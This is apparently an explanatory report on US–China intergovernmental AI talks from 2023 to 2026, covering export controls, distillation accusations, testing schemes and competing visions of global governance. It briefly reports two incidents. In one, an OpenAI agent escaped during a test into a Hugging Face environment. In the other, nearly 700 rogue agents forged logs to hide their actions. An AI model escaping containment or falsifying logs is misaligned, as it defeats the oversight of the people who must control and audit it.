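# What the United States and China want from international AI talks: risks, chip export controls and the United Nations

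## How the United States and China came to talk about AI

The United States and China are home to the world's leading AI companies, and since 2023 their governments have held occasional official talks about AI's dangers. Both say AI needs safeguards, but they want different things from the talks. American officials have mostly wanted to discuss harmful uses of AI by others, while keeping their country's technical lead and avoiding global regulation. Chinese officials stress human control over AI and equal access to it. They also want Washington to lift its limits on chip sales, and they want the United Nations (UN) at the centre of any international rules. Much of this disagreement was already clear at the first official meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

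### Basic concepts

The talks are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models on AI chips, which are processors built for that work, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200. A country that cannot get enough good chips is short of compute, the processing power available for training and running models. This gives the United States leverage over China, whose access to advanced AI chips it limits through export controls. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending specified goods, software or services to a foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls.

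An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Chinese developers release almost all their models this way. Doing so spreads the technology cheaply but weakens safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that users can alter a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge, and the developer then has little control over the protections built into it.

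Officials also worry about two different ways AI could do harm. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as a criminal group using a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A government worried about misuse will ask who can get hold of a model and what it will do for them, while one worried about loss of control has to ask how the model behaves when nobody intends harm.

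The boundary is not always clear. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) sorts the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunction and systemic risks. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes these categories from the International AI Safety Report. Malfunction is broader than loss of control, since it includes ordinary failures such as a false warning. In Xiao's example, which is among the more serious, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the people who contained it used an open Chinese model to help.

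### The agreement to talk

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, south of San Francisco, and affirmed the need to improve AI safety "through US-China government talks". *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, quotes this wording from the White House. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) listed this as one of the summit's three main results, along with renewed contact between the two militaries and work to stop Chinese exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

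Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced in principle that AI required cooperation, but saw it as a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, did not agree to hold the first formal talks until they met in Beijing in April 2024.

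The United States set narrow terms in advance. The day before the meeting, Martina and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that US officials had stressed that American policies would not be up for negotiation. That ruled out bargaining over export controls. A senior official told Radio Free Asia to expect an exchange of views on technical risks, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and no particular "deliverables". However, the same official said the delegation would raise China's rapid adoption of AI in its military and security services.

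### What each government said about Geneva

The two governments issued separate summaries, or readouts. The American one is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). The NSC is the National Security Council, the president's foreign and security policy staff. The official English version of the Chinese one, on the government's website, is gov.cn's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both are a few paragraphs long and follow roughly the same order.

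| | White House | gov.cn |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy", so that developing and developed countries can benefit | Centred on people; "beneficial, safe and fair" |
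| International rules | Continued work towards "global consensus", with no forum named | A global framework and standards, with the UN "as the main channel" |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | "U.S. restrictions and repression on China in the field of AI" |
| Next step | "open lines of communication", as part of managing competition | Both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

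The governments are close enough on the first three lines that a joint text looks possible, but they disagree on the next two. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no joint statement or concrete decisions, and that nobody had expected any.

Both complaints are vague. The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, guessed that it referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, though the official who briefed Radio Free Asia had talked about the Chinese military. Both readings concern misuse by a government, whereas American officials in 2026 worried first about criminals and terrorists. Camp and Bachman think Beijing's "restrictions" probably meant export controls, but neither readout uses the word "chip" or mentions loss of control or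 nuclear weapons.

The choice of translation slightly affects the meaning. The official English version describes the UN as "the main channel", while Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese foreign ministry's own text gives it "a leading role". The official version is also harsher on American policy, using "repression" where Geopolitechs has "pressure".

Although the American text did not mention the UN, the United States was willing to use the organisation to state principles. Two months earlier it had sponsored the first UN resolution on AI, and China was among the 123 co-sponsors. But the United States had not accepted China's proposal that the UN should be the main place for making rules. Camp and Bachman think China holds this position partly to keep the United States from controlling global safety standards.

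### Who was in the room

Four people who attended the meeting remember it as a disappointment. They told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, that the Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical, and that the conversation quickly turned to export controls. The usual explanation is that the two sides sent different kinds of experts. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a "mismatch" and blame it for the drift into politics and trade.

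The attendance lists only partly support that account. China sent diplomats as well as officials from its science, industry and economic planning ministries and its internet regulator. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who led the American delegation, specialised in technology but held national security and diplomatic posts.

The clearer difference was that China's delegation was led by Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than by the ministry's arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI. Geopolitechs concluded at the time that Beijing saw the dialogue first as a way to manage relations with the United States, much as it had treated climate talks, and only second as a discussion of AI safety. If that is right, adding a few more engineers to the Chinese delegation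 would not have changed much.

The staffing reflected a disagreement about the technology itself. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, so they found talk of loss of control "a bit abstract" and remote from how China was using AI. They also tended to suspect that any American proposal to limit a capability was a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its dangers, and he does not think China is behind the United States by choice.

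Chinese experts also had doubts. Geopolitechs reported that some believed China had already overtaken the United States in regulating AI, because Congress had passed no law on it and American AI safety relied on voluntary promises by companies. Most were more concerned about China's right to develop AI and how far American export controls and sanctions would reach. The fullest accounts of the Geneva meeting come from former US officials, who have some interest in explaining why it achieved so little. But the Chinese readout confirms their central point, that Beijing used the meeting to object to American restrictions.

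### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

One result followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi held their last meeting, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The United States had made this commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Camp and Bachman report that US officials had hoped China would agree to this early on, as a product of the Geneva talks six months before the Lima meeting.

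Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could do something together on AI. The Lima statement was the first time their leaders had jointly set a limit on what AI may decide. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described it more broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes early warning and communications. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, considers a complete ban on AI in that wider system unrealistic, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

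Neither side gave anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. They argue that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each government already favoured for its own reasons. They see this as a model for later understandings. It is also a reason to expect less from the same method on questions where one side would have to change what it does.

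### Why the talks lapsed

The United States and China never held a second round of the Geneva dialogue. After Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024, *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* (Lim, 2024) reported that both countries had agreed to one. The Chinese summary of the meeting also indicated this, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) dates the lapse to Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025, but the Biden administration could have held the round in the almost five months before then.

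The dialogue then lost its American support when Trump succeeded Biden. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue it but found them uninterested and far more laissez-faire about AI. The new administration's early decisions fit that account. Within days of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety and made American dominance in AI the stated policy. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could paralyse AI's development. Many in Washington saw AI as a winner-take-all race, which left little reason to talk to China about it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that contacts on AI between the two governments continued but dealt mainly with chips and compute.

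Beijing kept raising the subject in general terms. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the two sides listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, according to Fudan University, but set up no talks on its risks. Academics and former officials continued to meet privately. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University had run one such series for more than five years, and it produced a shared glossary of AI terms. These meetings could help prepare for government talks without committing either government to anything.

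A new model ended the lull. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The governments thus returned to the subject mainly over the danger of misuse. It is easier to imagine someone misusing a tool for breaking into computer systems than to imagine the runaway AI that Chinese officials had dismissed in Geneva.

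The leaders' meeting in May ended the silence, but dedicated talks took longer. Those planned for September would be the first official ones devoted only to AI in Trump's second term, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), some 28 months after Geneva. The main meetings of 2026 were:

- 13–15 May, Beijing: Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed.
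- September, New York: the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
- Late September, Washington: a two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted.
- November, Shenzhen: the APEC summit, which Fudan University had picked out in May as an occasion for further contact; the two governments had also set their next round of AI talks for November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

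## What the United States wants from the talks

The Trump administration has set out its position in a national strategy, an executive order and several speeches. It says that the United States leads the world in AI, and that this lead makes the country safer and gives it leverage over others. It argues that global regulation would mean giving up that lead, so talks with China should cover only specific dangers, such as AI-directed cyberattacks and criminals or terrorists getting hold of powerful models.

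### The lead and its uses

The White House published the strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It described AI as a race for "global dominance" in which the United States was ahead in data centres, computing hardware and models. The White House expects the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's technical standards and to gain the most from the technology, economically and militarily. This reasoning appears at more length in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a long excerpt from the strategy with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

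The administration wants to use the US lead in AI in two ways. American companies would sell allies "full-stack" packages of chips, models, applications and standards, so that those countries build on American instead of Chinese technology. Export controls would keep advanced chips away from adversaries, and allies would have to apply the same restrictions. The White House proposed to use tariffs against allies that sold China what American companies may not, along with a rule that extends US licensing to some goods made abroad with American technology.

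The White House linked the American lead to safety in a passage on testing. It reasoned that because American models are ahead, the dangerous capabilities testers find in them are ones adversaries will soon have, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks and develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On this view, a lead gives the United States time to prepare defences, though perhaps not much, since American officials usually estimate that China is only months behind.

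### Why the administration rejects global rules

The White House complained in the strategy that too many AI proposals from bodies such as the UN, the G7 and the G20 had called for burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2025, directly after a Chinese vice foreign minister who had asked for the UN to play a central role. According to the United Nations transcript, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He said that too much regulation slows innovation and that, by concentrating power, it makes people more likely to use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and climate change,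 among the ideological fixations that he thinks endanger progress.

Kratsios warned that badly used AI could weaken deterrence, destabilise relations between countries and strengthen political control over populations. But he wanted citizens, statesmen and sovereign nations to deal with these dangers, through "dealmaking and diplomacy" rather than the institutions others had proposed. He repeated his rejection of global AI governance at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

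At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports his claim that the people now warning that AI will kill everyone were the same people who had warned about global warming. He also announced that AI would officially be called "super intelligence", but the leaders who spoke after him kept using the old name. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and promised that the Justice Department would watch it closely.

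Trump was a little more cautious in November, when he told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on what he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist regulation", a narrower objection that would leave room for strict rules at home. But he has shown little interest in domestic rules either. On 14 September he dismissed calls for new federal rules, saying the country needed only a strong president, and called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

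### Voluntary testing and criminal law

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows most clearly what the administration prefers to regulation. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributes American leadership partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation" with heavy regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that he treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

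Under the order, government agencies design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and Trump specified that the provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for a new model.

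The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This helps explain why Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" on the morning of the September summit with Xi (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Criminal law is a reasonable response to hackers whom American police can reach, but it does little about foreign attackers beyond their reach or models that cause damage without being told to.

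The testing scheme also has gaps. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying which models it covers, and that it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to the government's existing testing centre. Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the administration had not released the criteria for its reviews by early September. The administration presents light regulation as its main selling point at home, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

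### What Washington wants to discuss with Beijing

Chen's sources, who spoke anonymously before the September talks, said the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They said it had raised the idea of American and Chinese AI companies "policing themselves" and sharing information to prevent such attacks. According to the sources, it also worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos and wanted to complain about Chinese companies copying American models.

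Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. He has also outlined plans to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, as IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) reported.

Roytburg sees a gap between this diplomacy and Trump's public statements. Two days after Trump rejected a globalist scheme, Bessent described a formal channel with America's main rival. The two are easier to reconcile than they look, because an agreement between two governments to warn each other would not create an international regulator or stop any company from building anything. The proposal for companies to police themselves is harder to reconcile with Trump's position, because two sets of companies can share information about attacks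 only if they agree on what to report, and that agreement would be a modest common standard.

The agenda also covers more than the administration's language suggests, because an "AI-directed cyberattack" can be one that no person ordered. According to OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers, the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 involved nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models, which forged logs to hide their actions. American officials can discuss such cases with China as a cybersecurity matter, without the language of existential risk that Kratsios rejected.

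### What changed after Biden, and what did not

Trump's rejection of global rules partly continues earlier US policy in stronger language. Michael Depp, then a researcher at CNAS, said the United States had long been sceptical of letting bodies like the UN create enforceable rules on AI, especially on autonomous weapons. He called the strategy a "rhetorical doubling down". He also said the United States had itself proposed the kind of vague code the White House now complains of, such as a political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

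The government still tests advanced models. The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Export controls on advanced chips have also continued under Trump, though he has loosened some of them.

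According to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, a comparison of the American and Chinese strategies of July 2025, Biden's government gave safety roughly the same standing as economic opportunity, while Trump's made it secondary. Trump's strategy never uses the phrase "AI safety", but it addresses similar concerns as questions of reliability, control and "novel national security risks".

Trump also reversed Biden's approach to selling American technology abroad. In its last weeks, in January 2025, the Biden administration proposed a framework to govern worldwide access to compute, and allies objected. Trump rescinded the framework and set out to promote exports. Just Security attributes part of this shift to different expectations about AI. Biden's chip policy was based largely on the idea that AI might soon start improving itself very quickly, which would make a small advantage at the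 frontier extremely valuable. Trump's strategy puts more emphasis on getting hospitals, farms, banks and factories to use AI.

As a result, the American agenda has moved from runaway AI, its focus at the Geneva talks, towards cyberattacks, which Chinese officials were readier to discuss. That leaves less time to discuss the dangers that had most worried Biden's officials.

### The distillation dispute

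The most contentious item on the American list is Chinese companies copying American models without permission through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer does not need to see the stronger model's parameters. Companies often use the same method on their own models to produce cheaper versions.

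The US government made the accusation in April 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. In June Kratsios named a company, accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to help create its own K3. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi came to Washington, three US security agencies issued an advisory that accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). According to The Straits Times, officials said the companies had probably acted "with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered the distillation.

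China's embassy in Washington called the April allegations "baseless". But Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. The officials are right that the technique is common, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. In his executive order, Trump treats the matter more severely, promising to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

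It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. These are opinions from people with different loyalties, and neither is supported by a measurement. A proper test would compare a Chinese model with a version of it trained without the outputs of American models, and only the Chinese companies can run that test.

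In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, estimated that China was three to six months behind the United States in AI. In 2026 the Commerce Department estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in August that China was winning in open-weight models and that it would not be surprising if Chinese models began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. In early December the strongest public models were still American. If Chinese models do begin to dominate, distillation will be a less convincing explanation for their progress, because copying a stronger model helps a developer catch up with it but gives no obvious way to pass it.

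If the American official is right, Chinese companies are getting some of the benefit of American compute without buying the chips, and export controls alone cannot stop them. American companies would have to get better at detecting and blocking customers who distill their models. If distillation is only one factor, blocking it would slow Chinese developers by less than American officials hope. Either way, the accusation complicates the talks, because American officials are asking American companies to share security information with companies that those officials accuse of stealing from them.

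### Coalitions instead of global rules

The administration has meanwhile brought willing countries together to work on supply chains and economic growth. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration about securing supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. For the first project, which is fairly small, the State Department plans three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million to build a system that certifies and tracks shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs service.

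The June summit also produced the joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, in which the United States and 34 other countries aligned themselves with a "pro-growth approach" to AI. As Tanner and colleagues describe them, both initiatives are meant to draw countries towards American suppliers and away from Chinese ones, and so turn the American technical lead into political influence, without limiting what anyone may build.

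Several CNAS researchers doubted in 2025 that this would be easy. Geoffrey Gertz thought Trump's trade policy had made allies question whether they could trust the United States as a partner. Vivek Chilukuri noted that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud companies, and that talk of "dominance" would not reassure them. The growth of Pax Silica since then suggests that many governments have put those concerns aside, at least for a non-binding declaration.

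The Carolina Principles are an exception because China signed them. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina at the start of September 2026, the United States urged members to take a hands-off approach to AI. The resulting agreement discourages governments from writing regulations specifically for AI. Chen called China's signature "a rare show of tech alignment with the U.S."

China already has such regulations, including rules for algorithms and training data and a requirement that companies label AI-generated content. Beijing probably did not mean to repeal them. Signing may simply have been an easy gesture a few weeks before a summit, since Chinese officials were telling the Americans that they saw the AI talks as one of the summit's main results. But signing also fits what Just Security had found a year earlier, that both governments wanted to manage AI's risks without holding back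 its development. Trump made a similar claim on the morning of the September summit, when he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

The United States and China disagree more sharply over who should make international AI rules than over whether to regulate AI. Still, the United States has not withdrawn completely from UN talks. In July 2026 it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which was open to all 193 member states. She spoke there about adoption, growth and liberty.

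### Disagreements in Washington

American officials disagree on how hard to press China. IANS, citing the New York Times, reported in November that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and much of the National Security Council staff had supported broader limits on China's access to advanced chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, had pushed for a softer approach.

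Bessent's position is less clear. He says economic policy should aim "to de-risk, not to decouple", meaning that the United States should reduce its dependence on China without cutting off trade. That aim is consistent with the government's wish to preserve its trade truce. But the New York Times also reported that he and Lutnick disagreed over technology restrictions, so the economic officials do not all hold the same view.

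Supporters of a tougher policy worry most about Trump. Before the November meeting, they feared he might reverse newly announced restrictions or offer to lift them in a bargain with Xi. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Trump, told the newspaper that the president is often held back by "his belief that he can get the deal nobody else can get".

Outside the administration, Harding (2026), of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, argues for tighter controls in *Xi Comes to Washington*. He wants Trump to refuse any agreement that sends China more of America's most advanced chips or weakens the existing controls. He would judge a summit by whether China carries out its earlier promises, and he expects little from AI guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. In September 2026, Congress was considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips to China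 and close smuggling loopholes.

Some of the companies that created the American lead want mutual limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council in September that no country could manage AI alone. He proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Employees at both companies have called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced work to keep its risks manageable.

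These companies have commercial interests too. Roytburg observes that a few rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models that compete with free Chinese ones. These interests are a reason to look carefully at the design of any rules the companies propose, but they don't make the companies wrong about the risks. Harding, who does not want a programme like theirs, agrees that promises need checking.

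### Whether a lead makes agreement easier

The United States assumes that being ahead in AI helps in negotiations, and there is some sense in this. The leading country has things the other side wants, including chips and experience testing the most capable models. It is also likely to meet new dangers first and can warn others about them. If it is well ahead, it can accept a delay without losing its lead.

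The history of the talks only weakly supports the American theory. The United States was ahead in 2024, but the Geneva dialogue still lapsed. China was more interested in talks in 2026, after its companies had announced products they described as Mythos-like and its cyberspace regulator had warned publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks". This suggests that Beijing's interest grew as its own models became more dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the American theory. But these are only two cases, and other things had changed by 2026. Mythos had alarmed both governments, the Hugging Face attack had shown that the danger was real, and both presidents wanted a calm relationship.

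One country's lead can also make both countries reluctant to accept limits. The country behind may see any limit as an attempt to keep it there, which is how Chinese officials tended to read American proposals in 2024. Shortly before the September talks, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that limits on frontier models should apply equally to both countries. The country ahead also has a reason to refuse, since a limit would take away the advantage it is trying to protect. Trump makes this point when he promises not to stifle AI's growth.

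The United States leads China by a wide margin in computing power, but only by months in AI models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. American leverage therefore comes mostly from hardware, and it may not last. Harding cites analysts who think Washington has only two to three years to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power.

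This kind of leverage is useful in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to offer some of it. Harding advises keeping all of it, which might protect the lead but gives China no new reason to accept limits. So far the administration has asked mainly for things that require neither country to give up much, such as warnings about incidents and exchanges of testing methods. A lead may help the United States get these, but China has its own reasons to want them.

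## What China wants from the talks

Chinese officials argue that every country has a right to develop AI, that a technical lead does not entitle one country to set terms for the rest, and that restricting technology in the name of security discriminates against countries that are catching up. They want AI to stay under human control, but they want any limits to apply equally to American and Chinese models, under rules with the legitimacy of the UN, where every state has a seat. Beijing also wants the United States to ease its chip export controls and to put no special restrictions on the open-weight models that Chinese companies give away.

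### How the argument developed

Xi first put these ideas together in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese government said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed both exclusive groups that hold other countries back and the disruption of AI supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", its usual phrase for American sanctions and export controls. It also backed discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI.

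Premier Li Qiang presented a longer programme, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own strategy. The plan begins by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" (translated in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Economists use "public good" for something that many people can use at once without using it up, such as a weather forecast. A model that anyone can download comes fairly close, but an AI chip doesn't, because only one buyer can have it. The phrase still suits Beijing, because if AI belongs to everyone, a country that withholds the means of building it can't claim to be only declining to sell, since it is depriving others of something.

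Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compared the two countries' AI plans in *Reading between the lines*. One of them, Iria Puyosa, noted that the Chinese tied AI to the UN's development goals and to national sovereignty, while the Americans aimed to dominate the market, a goal that developing countries could find confrontational. Puyosa was also somewhat suspicious of China's proposal for an "orderly and free flow of data", because Chinese officials who insist on secure data flows often mean that the state should control them.

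Xi restated the case in July 2026, when he attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for open innovation, secure and controllable AI, respect for different civilisations, and a global governance framework based on consensus. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against creating "new historical injustice".

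"AI for good" translates a Chinese phrase for AI that tends towards the good. Chinese officials usually pair it with "for all", meaning that everyone should benefit. The phrase has wide appeal, and a UN agency holds an annual summit under the same English name, but it does not define which uses are bad. The "intelligence gap", or "digital and intelligent divide", is the gap between countries that can build and use AI and countries that cannot. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Chinese officials gave closing this gap as a reason for founding a new international organisation.

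In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. A Chinese programme that prioritises training and access is therefore close to what governments say they want, even if it disappoints many of the researchers and campaigners at the same meetings.

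### What Chinese officials mean by control

In Shanghai, Xi asked governments to build monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems so that AI is "always under human control". This was his first known speech to mention loss of control over AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre. Arcesati made the point in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments hosted at Stanford University.

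But Chinese officials have called for "controllable" technology for years, and Arcesati points out that the word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic products. In an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal, human control included preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. When Beijing asks American negotiators for human control, it may be asking for several things, only one of which concerns AI systems that stop obeying people.

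### Equal limits

In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Although he had just called for more security rules, he objected to governments treating their own security as a reason to keep technology from everyone else.

Chinese officials used this argument against the United States that summer. Xiao recounts that when Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies during the dispute over distillation, China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". China's own conduct weakens the complaint somewhat. The China National Vulnerability Database announced that it had found what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Xiao discusses this alongside American restrictions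 on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and worries that such measures could escalate and undermine the talks.

Equal limits are harder to define. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media called for them before the September talks, but the same rule can affect the two countries very differently. If both governments stopped companies from publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability, American companies that sell closed models would hardly be affected, while Chinese companies would lose their main way of reaching foreign users. A ceiling on training compute would restrict American companies more, because they have far more compute. Even if both governments accepted the principle of equal limits, they would still have to negotiate what to limit.

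### What Beijing asks of Washington

China has not published a list of demands. Xiao, who is broadly sympathetic to the Chinese case, complains that Beijing has yet to state a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue and has left the Americans to propose many of the items. Outsiders have to infer China's aims from official complaints and from scholars at Chinese state universities.

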